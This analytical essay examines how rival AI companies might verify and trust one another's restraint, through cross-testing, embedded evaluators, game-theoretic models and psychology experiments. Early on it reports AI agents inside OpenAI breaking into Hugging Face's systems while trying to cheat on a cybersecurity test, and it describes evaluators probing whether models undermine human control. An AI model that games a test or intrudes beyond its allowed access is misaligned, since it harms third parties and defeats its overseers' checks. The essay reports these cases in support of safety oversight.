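None of these physical checks shows whether a company has met a safety standard. A rival can start to check that by testing the company's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results in August. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but found that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's models or better. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes.

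The exercise is encouraging because each company found faults in a direct competitor's models without getting its weights or training methods. But the companies tested models that were already on the market, so each learned little about how fast the other was developing its next one.

Such tests also come too late to catch some dangers. In July 2026, AI agents inside OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems, therefore wants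 outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to "ongoing, employee-like access" for independent evaluators, who would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. Altman called it a great idea and said OpenAI would follow. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that called for independent outside reviewers.

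Anthropic announced its first arrangement on this scale, with METR, on 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR, on 16 November. The table gives the main arrangements, based on NDTV's description for Anthropic and thezvi's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* for OpenAI.

| Evaluator and company | Form of access | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Risks, incidents and company practices |
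| SecureBio at Anthropic | A narrow review that needs Anthropic's approval to publish | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR at OpenAI | Agreed access to models and records from one training run | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward |
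| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers working inside the company | What happens inside models during training |

METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to the September promise. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR may challenge them publicly without revealing what they cover. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing.

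OpenAI's arrangements with its evaluators are more restricted. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also approve individual members of the evaluation teams in many cases.

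Some of the terms for outside evaluators had improved since the summer. In a pilot that ended in August, METR and the research group Redwood each sent one person to examine OpenAI's systems. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could publish only a broad summary and couldn't disclose redactions. Apollo Research can now explain publicly how redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to disclose such limits essential to the deal.

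Money can compromise an evaluator too. The first partner Anthropic named was the consulting company Accenture, and Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for that work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that evaluators who work inside an AI company should have no other significant business with it.

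Even with full access, a small team can miss a lot. When METR and another nonprofit investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, they had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The two nonprofits admitted in their report that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Inspectors of a pace agreement would face a similar problem if they had to search a company's training records for signs of a secret project.

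By late November, neither company had announced that its evaluators would check its pace. Fudenberg and Koh had suggested that embedded evaluators could let rivals see each other's progress sooner, but METR's job at both companies is to judge safety. Thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four projects tests whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. An agreement on standards would need such a test too. METR works inside both companies, so it could in principle tell each whether the other was keeping to an agreed limit, without revealing anything else. It would need wider access to do so, because it examines only one training run at OpenAI, and the company could keep to the limit in that run and break it in another.

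## Mistrust and how rivals can reduce it

Inspectors can check whether a rival has slowed down, but not whether it would be willing to. A company that must choose before its rival acts therefore has to rely on trust, the probability it assigns to the rival being willing to slow down in return. If trust is too low, the two companies will race even if both would rather hold back.

### How much trust restraint requires

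In the assurance game, a company gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Suppose it gives its rival a probability *t* of being willing, and expects a willing rival to hold back and an unwilling one to race. On average it then gets

- 4*t* from holding back
- 3*t* + 2(1 − *t*) from racing.

Holding back is at least as good as racing when 4*t* ≥ *t* + 2, or *t* ≥ 2/3. Suppose two companies would each hold back if the other did, but each thinks there is only a 60% chance that the other is willing to do the same. Each expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so both race, even though neither has reasoned badly or wants to beat the other. Each gets 2, when both could have had 4 by holding back.

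Compared with racing, a company that holds back loses 2 if its rival races and gains 1 if its rival also holds back, so the threshold for trust is 2/(2 + 1), or 2/3. The political scientist Robert Jervis thought the possible loss mattered most. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), he argued that a state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what others do. If holding back alone were worth 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to 1/2, and the companies with 60% trust could both hold back.

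Avoiding a race requires trust on both sides. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) points out that a company that trusts its rival completely will still race if it knows the rival doesn't trust it, because it expects the rival to race. Even with enough trust on both sides, mutual racing remains an equilibrium.

Taking turns can lower the trust a company needs before it holds back. Suppose one company chooses first, and its rival sees the choice before making its own. If the company races, the rival races too, and the company gets 2. If it holds back, a willing rival follows, so it expects 4*t*. It therefore needs trust of only 50%, and at 60% it would hold back first. Mutual racing is then no longer an equilibrium between two willing companies.

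This works less well if the rival might mistake restraint for racing. If a willing rival makes this mistake with probability *π*, and races in response, the company expects 4*t*(1 − *π*) from holding back. At 60% trust, it will hold back first only if *π* is at most 1/6. If *π* is 1/4, it needs trust of 2/3, the same as when both choose at the same time.

### How precautions become a spiral

Rivals often misread each other because the same act can serve defence or attack. Jervis calls it a security dilemma when a state's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain saw its own navy as protection for its shipping and Germany's as a weapon aimed at Britain. But the British navy could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whether or not Britain intended to.

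Jervis traces the resulting spiral to two linked failures of empathy. A government doesn't see that its own precautions frighten others, so when they arm in response, it concludes that they must be aggressive. At a Senate hearing in 1949, for example, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that no country had reason to fear the new NATO alliance unless it was planning an attack, which implied that any country that objected had bad intentions.

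Chips could set off a similar spiral in AI. In Gan's model, both countries keep installing them during a pause, and a country might do this only so that it can restart quickly if the other cheats. Suppose a company has 75% trust in its rival and then learns that the rival has bought a large stock of chips. The company is certain that an unwilling rival would buy them, and thinks there is only a 50% chance that a willing one would. Its trust drops to 60% (0.375/0.625), so it races, and the rival may take this as proof that it was right to buy the chips. If the company had realised that nine in ten willing rivals would buy chips as insurance, its trust would have fallen only to 73%, which is enough for restraint.

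A government can also overlook the possibility of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, and favoured building, but did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

Scholars disagree about how often conflicts arise this way. In a 2005 book on trust between states, the political scientist Andrew Kydd concluded that spirals between sides that want only security probably make up a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this need not hold when rivals meet repeatedly. In their model, one side acts first in each period, and the other may mistake a peaceful act for a hostile one. If both sides know when this has happened, two sides willing to cooperate eventually learn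 to trust each other. If the side that acted doesn't know, the hostile response looks unprovoked, and a single mistake can start a permanent conflict. This remains fairly likely even when mistakes are very rare.

AI companies would therefore have reason to tell each other what they think they have seen their rivals doing, as well as what they are doing themselves. If a company learned that a rival had mistaken its safety experiment for a new training run, it could at least try to correct the mistake before the rival reacted.

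### Signals that an untrustworthy rival would not send

A company that is willing to cooperate can't prove it by saying so, because an unwilling one would say the same. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argued that a willing side can convince others by doing something that would be too damaging for an unwilling side. In his account, reassurance is possible if trustworthy sides will risk more to cooperate than untrustworthy ones will.

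Kydd developed this idea with a two-round model, which Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. Both sides choose at the same time in each round, and each sees the other's first-round choice before the second round begins. The stakes can be smaller in the first round. For instance, two AI companies might halt work on a minor model before deciding whether to do the same with their most powerful ones.

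In the running example, suppose a willing company has the payoffs of the assurance game. An unwilling one has the same payoffs, except that it gets 4 from racing alone and 3 from mutual restraint. Each company thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is willing, which is too low for a willing company to hold back if there is only one round. But suppose that willing companies hold back in the first round and unwilling ones race, and that two companies trust each other once both have held back. The table shows a company's average gain from each first-round choice, compared with both sides racing throughout.

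| Stakes in the first round, as a share of the second | Willing company holds back | Willing company races | Unwilling company holds back | Unwilling company races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 40% | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 80% | −0.04 | 0.24 | −0.28 | 0.48 |

The 0.28 in the middle row is the sum of the average results from two rounds. In the first round, a willing company has a 30% chance of gaining 2 and a 70% chance of losing 2, which averages −0.8, or −0.32 at 40% stakes. The second round adds 0.6, because the company has a 30% chance of finding a willing partner, which is worth 2 in that round.

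When the first round is worth 40% of the second, a willing company does better by holding back and an unwilling one by racing, so restraint is good evidence of willingness. At 20%, an unwilling company would also hold back, to cheat in the more important second round. At 80%, even a willing company finds restraint too risky. With these payoffs, restraint signals willingness when the first round is worth between 35% and 55% of the second. At 10% trust, the range shrinks to 10.5% to 11.8%.

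Kydd concluded that states that only want security can find a suitable signal "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", but this depends on how much an unwilling side could gain by cheating later. Suppose an unwilling company gets 5 from racing alone and 4 from mutual restraint, as in the prisoner's dilemma used so far. When trust is below about 29%, no size of first round can then separate willing companies from unwilling ones. The unwilling company has so much to gain in the second round that it would sacrifice more in the first than a willing one would. This could be a serious problem in AI if a company expected one late betrayal to win the whole race.

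Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about one another, doubt that signals of the right size are often available. They argue that a concession is usually either too dangerous for a peaceful state to make or easy enough for a hostile one to fake. Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found some support for both the model and the realists' doubts. Willing players reassured each other best when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as the model predicts. But they cooperated less often than predicted, and even the best signals left them with considerable doubt. Low trust at the start also made cooperation harder, although the model implies that smaller first steps should solve that problem.

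### A rival that may never stop

Some rivals may be impossible to reassure. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that have developed a technology to the point where each would rather stop if the other also stopped. Each firm is either rational or will never stop, and neither knows which kind its rival is. A firm that stops can't start again, and its rival notices only after a random delay. The danger continues until both have stopped.

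The result depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational.

- If trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that is certain to end in disaster, even when both firms are in fact rational.
- If trust is intermediate, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately and another in which they never stop.
- If trust is high, rational firms are less likely to race forever. When the odds that a rival is rational are twice the level at which this zone begins, the chance of an endless race between two rational firms is at most 1/4, and at three times that level it is at most 1/9.

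In this model, faster detection can make stopping harder. Two rational firms might stop together on an agreed date, or one might stop first and hope that the other follows. The table compares a firm's choices in one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, in which trust is about 8% and disaster strikes after an average of one year of racing. The values come from their formulas and are in multiples of a firm's current yearly profit, with time in years.

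| Average delay before a firm notices a stop | Stop on the agreed date | Keep racing until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

When it takes three years to confirm that a rival has stopped, neither firm would stop first, because stopping first is worth less to it than racing forever. But the two can stop together on an agreed date. A firm that waited for confirmation would probably spend years in a dangerous race even if its rival had already stopped.

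When the delay is one year, each firm does better by waiting for confirmation than by stopping on the agreed date, so neither stops. Because stopping first is still worth less than racing forever, they keep racing until a disaster occurs.

With a detection delay of three months, stopping first is worthwhile because a rational rival would soon notice and follow. In this illustration, faster detection does harm once the delay falls below about 2.3 years and helps only once it falls below about seven months. A modest improvement in verification could therefore break an agreement to stop together without giving either firm enough confidence to stop first.

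Fast detection can't fully replace trust. If it took three months to detect that a rival had stopped, the chance that two rational firms race forever could still be as high as 56%. Immediate detection lowers that maximum only to 30%. If trust in this illustration were below about 5%, both firms would race to disaster however quickly they could detect a stop.

These trust levels are low because racing is so dangerous in the example that a successful stop is worth 10, compared with 1.18 for a race. If the danger were smaller, stopping would require more trust. Real companies can also restart if they find that a rival is still racing, which makes stopping first less risky than in the model. But even a rational rival would behave like the type that never stops if it were convinced that the danger is small.

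### Small concessions, announced in advance

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for one side in the Cold War to begin reducing tension without waiting for a treaty. That side would announce a series of small concessions, none of which should leave it unable to defend itself, and invite its rival to respond in kind. It would carry out the plan for a time even without a response. It could take larger steps if its rival responded well, and would retaliate in proportion if its rival took advantage, then return to conciliation. Osgood called the plan GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. President Kennedy tried something similar with the Soviet Union in 1963.

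In Osgood's plan one side moves first, which avoids the endless waiting that conditional promises can cause. Jervis also recommended dividing a large exchange into small ones. Each side then loses little if the other cheats, and gains far less by cheating than by continuing to cooperate.

Psychologists tested parts of the plan in the laboratory. Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner (1976), in *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation*, studied how retaliation affects later attempts at peace. Sixty women played a modified prisoner's dilemma against a simulated opponent. They could threaten it with a ten-point penalty if it didn't cooperate. When a participant imposed the penalty, the opponent retaliated by taking 0, 5, 10 or 20 points from her, depending on her group. The opponent then began to promise cooperation and kept its promises. In the first set of rounds after this change,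 women who had lost ten points, the same number they had taken, cooperated more than those who had lost 5 or 20.

This supports Osgood's advice to respond proportionately to exploitation. Weak retaliation may make later kindness look like weakness, and harsh retaliation may leave a grudge, but the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. The stakes were also small, and the result covers only the first rounds after the promises began.

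These experiments can't show whether a real opponent's concessions deserve trust, because the researchers decided in advance what the simulated opponent would do. In *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, Lindskold (1979) had 96 people play three sets of ten rounds against such an opponent. It cooperated half the time in the first set. In the second, it either continued to do so or announced and carried out a conciliatory strategy that included some retaliation. In the third, it always cooperated. Some participants chose before the opponent, some after it and some at the same time. This design can measure how people respond to conciliation and whether the order of moves matters, but no participant faced an opponent that made concessions in order to cheat later.

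Kydd's model suggests that, under Osgood's plan, a concession small enough to be safe may also be small enough for an untrustworthy side to make just to seem trustworthy. A series of concessions partly solves this problem, since a side that meant to cheat would have to keep making them to maintain the deception. But an untrustworthy side might still do so if it had enough to gain at the end.

### What would convince a rival AI company

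Trust between AI companies may be low from the start, partly because people who distrusted one company founded another. Public statements in favour of a slower pace and pledges that a company can revise do little to build trust, because both are easy to make.

An expensive act is stronger evidence that a company is willing to slow down if an unwilling company would lose more by doing it. A large donation to safety research costs both kinds of company about the same, so it mainly shows that the donor can afford it. Delaying the release of a finished model costs revenue, but an unwilling company could still use the model internally to build the next one. A rival would learn more if the company lent a large share of its chips to outside researchers for a year. A company that intended to slow down would lose mainly revenue, while one that intended to race would also lose the progress it wanted.

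If a company let evaluators see every large training run, that would also be strong evidence that it is willing to slow down, because the evaluators would discover any secret project. But a company that is willing to slow down might still refuse, to protect its trade secrets. The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI are weaker evidence of this willingness, because their job is to judge safety rather than the pace of development.

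A company's support for a strict law can be a costly signal if the law is likely to pass and would hold the company back. The signal is weaker if the law would mostly burden competitors or require what the company already does. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department is similarly hard to interpret, because the customers the company gained may have made up for the business it lost.

Leaders may also convince rivals of their intentions by taking a personal political risk. *Getting Your Message Across*, a thesis on nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States, argues that American policymakers believed a signal when Soviet leaders made themselves politically vulnerable by sending it. The nearest equivalent in an AI company might be a chief executive who slowed development against the wishes of investors who could remove him.

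The main objection to such concessions is that a rival may take advantage of them. Jervis warned against needless spirals, but he also warned against conciliating an aggressor. In the 1930s, British leaders believed that Hitler wanted only to correct limited grievances, partly because of their views about how the First World War had begun. Their conciliatory policy might have worked if Germany had wanted security, but it helped an aggressor. A rival may also demand more in return from a side that seems to need cooperation badly.

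A concession can be worthwhile even when the rival will probably exploit it. In the two-round example with 40% stakes, a willing company has a 70% chance of being exploited if it holds back, but it still gains on average. If the rival also holds back, the company has found a partner for the more important second round, and if the rival exploits it, the company learns not to hold back again. This only works if there is a second round, so it wouldn't help a company that could lose the whole race through one concession.

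## How hostility changes what a group wants and what it believes

The companies in the examples so far care about a rival's success only because it affects their own profits and safety. Groups in conflict often also want their rivals to do badly. One group may dislike another for who its members are, apart from any conflict of interest, and count the other's losses as gains. This hostility can make restraint unattractive even to a company that fears disaster and trusts its rival. Hostility is also associated with mistaken beliefs. People tend to rate a proposal lower when an opponent makes it, and to overestimate how much their opponents resent them.

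### Counting a rival's loss as a gain

Suppose a company values each outcome at its own payoff minus *h* times its rival's. If *h* is 0, it doesn't care how the rival does. If *h* is 0.5, it would give up 1 unit of its own payoff to make the rival lose more than 2. The table applies this to the assurance game.

| What the two companies do | Payoff without hostility | Payoff with hostility *h* | At *h* = 0.2 | At *h* = 0.5 |
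|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 − 4*h* | 3.2 | 2 |
| The company races alone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 − 2*h* | 1.6 | 1 |
| The company holds back alone | 0 | −3*h* | −0.6 | −1.5 |

Racing alone is still worth 3 to a hostile company, because the rival then gets nothing. Mutual restraint becomes worth less to it, because the rival benefits too. Once *h* passes 0.25, mutual restraint is worth less than 3, and the company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If both companies are this hostile, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the profits and dangers of the technology haven't changed. Both still prefer mutual restraint to a race if *h* is below 1.

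Verification alone can't help at that point, as in any prisoner's dilemma played once. At an *h* of 0.5, a penalty would have to exceed 1 to stop a hostile company from racing alone. One company's hostility is enough to start a race if the other company knows about it.

Below 0.25, restraint is still possible but requires more trust. Holding back is at least as good as racing when the probability that the rival is willing to hold back is at least

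- (2 + *h*)/(3 − 3*h*).

The trust a company needs in its rival before it will hold back is two-thirds when *h* is 0, as found earlier, and rises to 78% when *h* is 0.1 and 92% when it is 0.2. A company with 80% trust would therefore hold back at 0.1 but race at 0.2. Goodwill lowers the trust needed. If a company added a fifth of its rival's payoff to its own instead of subtracting it, it would need only 50%.

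Hostility also makes it harder to agree on a safety standard. In the earlier example, two companies preferred different rules, and each year the winner got 3 and the loser got 2. If *h* is 0.2, giving in is worth 1.4 a year (2 − 0.2 × 3) and winning is worth 2.6 (3 − 0.2 × 2). Hostility therefore means that a company loses less by waiting and gains more by winning. With a discount rate of 10%, the average wait in the slowest equilibrium grows from 2.5 years to 4.3. If *h* were above two-thirds, each company would rather have no common rule than accept its rival's.

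### Enmity in a race to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a group's feelings about its rivals affect the risk of disaster. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

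A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Enmity is broader than the hostility in the previous example, because a team may dread a rival's victory for commercial or political reasons without disliking anyone.

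Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities. The leader has a lead of Δ over the second team and chooses a safety level *s*. If the second team lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. To win instead, it would have to cut its own safety level to just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff would then be about *s* − Δ. It has no reason to do this as long as

- *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

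The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.1, a tenth of the speed a team would lose by being fully safe. At an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, which leaves a 90% risk of disaster. At an enmity of 0.2, it can choose 0.5, which cuts the risk to 50%. The second team would then gain nothing by undercutting the leader, because its payoff would be 0.4 if it let the leader win (0.8 × 0.5) and at most 0.4 if it undercut (0.5 − 0.1).

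Reducing enmity lowers the risk more when enmity is already low. With the same lead, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk only from 90% to 80%, while halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the risk from 50% to zero. Making bitter rivals slightly less bitter would therefore do little for safety unless it led to something more, such as an agreement.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams are safest when they know the least. The table shows the results of their formulas for teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

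| Number of teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if all teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about capabilities can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race or only endanger a victory it would have had anyway. A leader that sees a rival close behind knows it must cut safety to stay ahead. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, because it is unlikely to win otherwise. When two teams each know only their own capability, they still run a risk of 33% as enmity approaches zero, because their scores end up so close that a tiny cut in safety could decide the race.

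More teams usually mean more danger, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. But adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. If capabilities range from 0 to 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. This happens because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

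The result about information may be weaker evidence than it seems against placing evaluators inside companies so that rivals can see each other's progress, because the teams in this model choose their safety levels once and can't make an agreement. They can use information only to judge how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other and can use information to catch cheating. Both results could hold if evaluators reported whether a company was keeping to an agreed limit but not how capable its unreleased models were. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

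Rivals may be able to lower enmity without coming to like each other. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add to the model a pledge by every company to donate a share of any enormous profits to good causes. If the winner gives away a share *τ* of the prize, enmity is multiplied by

- (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*),

where *d* is how bad the companies consider the donations, on the same scale as enmity. Suppose enmity is 1, the lead is 0.1 and *d* is 0.2. A pledge of half the prize lowers the risk from 90% to 82%, and a pledge of 90% lowers it to 18%. The pledge would take effect only if every competitor signed, so no company would risk giving its winnings away while others kept theirs. Bova and colleagues find that companies would often benefit from signing, especially when the race is dangerous.

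A pledge to give away the winnings faces a commitment problem, because a company that won the race might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts and keep the money. The pledge also reduces only the hostility that comes from what the winner would keep. A group that couldn't bear to see a particular rival build the technology first would still want to race, even if that rival gave away all the money.

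### Do people want to harm another group?

The illustration assumes that a group will give something up to make its rival worse off. Experiments with money suggest that people readily favour their own group but seldom pay just to hurt another group.

In experiments published in 1971, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues created groups that had almost nothing at stake. In one experiment, they told schoolboys in Bristol that their groups were based on whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, but assigned them at random. The boys didn't know who else was in their group. Each boy divided points, worth small amounts of money, between an anonymous member of his own group and an anonymous member of the other group, and could give none to himself.

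One set of choices ran from 19 points for the boy's own group and 25 for the other, through 13 each, to 7 and 1. Choices leaned towards keeping the boy's own group ahead, even though this meant fewer points for it. Each step in that direction took 1 point from his own group and 2 from the other, so a boy who gave the other group's points an *h* above 0.5 would have chosen 7 and 1. Concern for fairness complicates this reading, since it would pull a boy towards 13 each.

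In 2008, Nir Halevy and his colleagues published a game that separated the wish to help one's own group from the wish to harm another. Two groups of three people played, and each person received tokens to keep or contribute to one of two pools. A token was worth 2 units of money to someone who kept it. If they contributed it to either pool, each member of their own group received 1 unit, but if they chose the second pool, each member of the other group also lost 1 unit.

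Harming the other group therefore cost no more than helping one's own. Anyone who contributed at all and had even a slightly positive *h* should have used the second pool, but nearly all contributions went to the first. Letting each group's members talk among themselves beforehand increased contributions to the first pool but not to the second.

In a comparison game without the harmless pool, people could help their group only by harming the other, and many did. That game is closer to an AI race, where progress that benefits a company's staff and investors also hurts its rival. A company can therefore act as if it were hostile even when its members only want their own side to do well. In that case, offering them a way to succeed without damaging the rival may work better than trying to make them like the rival.

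Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu reached a similar conclusion in a 2014 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies). Across 212 results, people cooperated more with members of their own group than with members of another, by about 0.32 standard deviations. This means that a person facing a member of their own group would be more cooperative than a person facing an outsider about 59% of the time. The preference came mainly from extra generosity towards people's own group, with little sign of a wish to harm the other.

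People's tendency to cooperate more with their own group was also stronger when two people's results depended on each other's choices, and when both knew which group the other belonged to. This suggests that people cooperate with their own group partly because they expect its members to cooperate in return. If so, some of what looks like hostility between groups is a lack of trust, which rivals could reduce with the signals and small concessions described earlier.

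These studies suggest that a high *h* is unusual, at least among strangers in groups that a researcher has just created. They are weaker evidence about rivals with years of grievances, and an average doesn't show the few people who do want to cause harm. If one of those people runs a company, the typical person's goodwill may not matter much.

### Proposals from the wrong side

People may judge a proposal by who made it as much as by its terms. Psychologists use the term reactive devaluation for the tendency to rate a proposal lower because it comes from an opponent. In an early experiment during the Cold War, Constance Stillinger and her colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to make deep cuts in their nuclear weapons. Among those told that the plan came from President Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States.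 The figure was 80% among those told it came from unnamed policy analysts, and 44% among those told it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, tested reactive devaluation on people living through the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. In their first study, Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians than when they attributed it to the Israeli government. In the second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side.

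Whom people counted as the other side depended on their politics as well as their nationality. The Israeli government at the time was dovish, meaning that it favoured compromise. When a proposal was attributed to that government, Jewish hawks, who distrusted compromise, and Arab participants both thought the terms relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, while Jewish doves did not. A leader's offer can therefore meet the same suspicion from a faction at home as from the rival.

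Some of this suspicion is reasonable. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010), another study of Israeli opinion, points out that when people are unsure what a proposal would do for them, an opponent's support for it is useful evidence. Suppose a company thinks that half of all possible safety rules are fair and half favour its rival, and that the rival is four times as likely to propose a rule that favours itself as a fair one. When the rival proposes a rule whose effects are hard to predict, the company should put the chance that it is fair at 20%.

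The same logic can wreck an agreement, because a group then undervalues even a fair offer from its rival, and the rival can't easily correct this. A group may also think better of its own offer when the other side rejects it. In an experiment reported in *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession*, Israeli Jews read a news story about an Israeli proposal for compromise, and they rated the proposal more highly when the story said that the Palestinians had rejected it. A negotiator who accepts an offer too eagerly may therefore persuade the other side that it gave away too much.

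In Stillinger's experiment, the plan lost little support when it came from unnamed analysts instead of the president. If the same holds for AI, companies might judge a safety standard more fairly when it comes from a body they consider neutral than when a competitor proposes the same text.

### Accepting the problem but rejecting the other side's answer

A proposal can get this treatment even when both sides agree about the danger. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018), in *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy*, asked why the United States had failed to pass national climate legislation. Most Republicans in their national panels of about 1,060 Americans each believed in human-caused climate change, although the usual explanation for the failure is that Republicans doubt it. In 2014, 70% of Republicans and 93% of Democrats agreed more than they disagreed with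 four statements: that climate change is happening, that people are largely responsible, that it is dangerous, and that cutting emissions would reduce it. In 2016, the figures were 63% and 89%.

In the 2014 panel, the researchers also described one of two policies for making companies pay for carbon emissions. One was a cap on emissions with tradable permits, an idea associated with Democrats. The other was a carbon tax offset by cuts in other taxes, an idea some conservatives had promoted. The researchers told some participants that Democrats in Congress had proposed the policy and Republicans opposed it, and told the rest the reverse. The table shows average support on a scale from −3 to 3.

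| Participants | Their own party proposed the policy | The other party proposed the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 1.45 | 0.85 |
| Republicans | 0.67 | −0.07 |

The party label shifted support by 0.60 points among Democrats and 0.74 among Republicans. The policy itself mattered less, with average support 0.33 points higher for the carbon tax than for the cap. Labels also affected whether people agreed to email their representative in support of the policy. Among Democrats, 43% agreed when their own party had proposed it and 30% when the other party had. Among Republicans, the figures were 30% and 22%. Yet 86% of all participants said that a good citizen should give more weight to a policy's content than to the parties' positions.

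These effects are moderate, at 10% to 12% of the scale. They could defeat a proposal that was already close to failing, but not one with broad support. On average, Democrats still supported policies that Republicans had proposed, and Republicans were close to neutral about policies that Democrats had proposed.

The experiment also can't separate dislike of the other party from loyalty to one's own, because every participant who read that the other party had proposed a policy also read that their own party opposed it. Loyalty may well matter more. In a statistical analysis, the party label affected people's support mainly through what they thought members of their own party believed, and this effect was about five times as strong as the effect through their beliefs about the other party. But people may also assume that their own party agrees with them, so the analysis doesn't establish whether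 their own view or their belief about their party's view came first.

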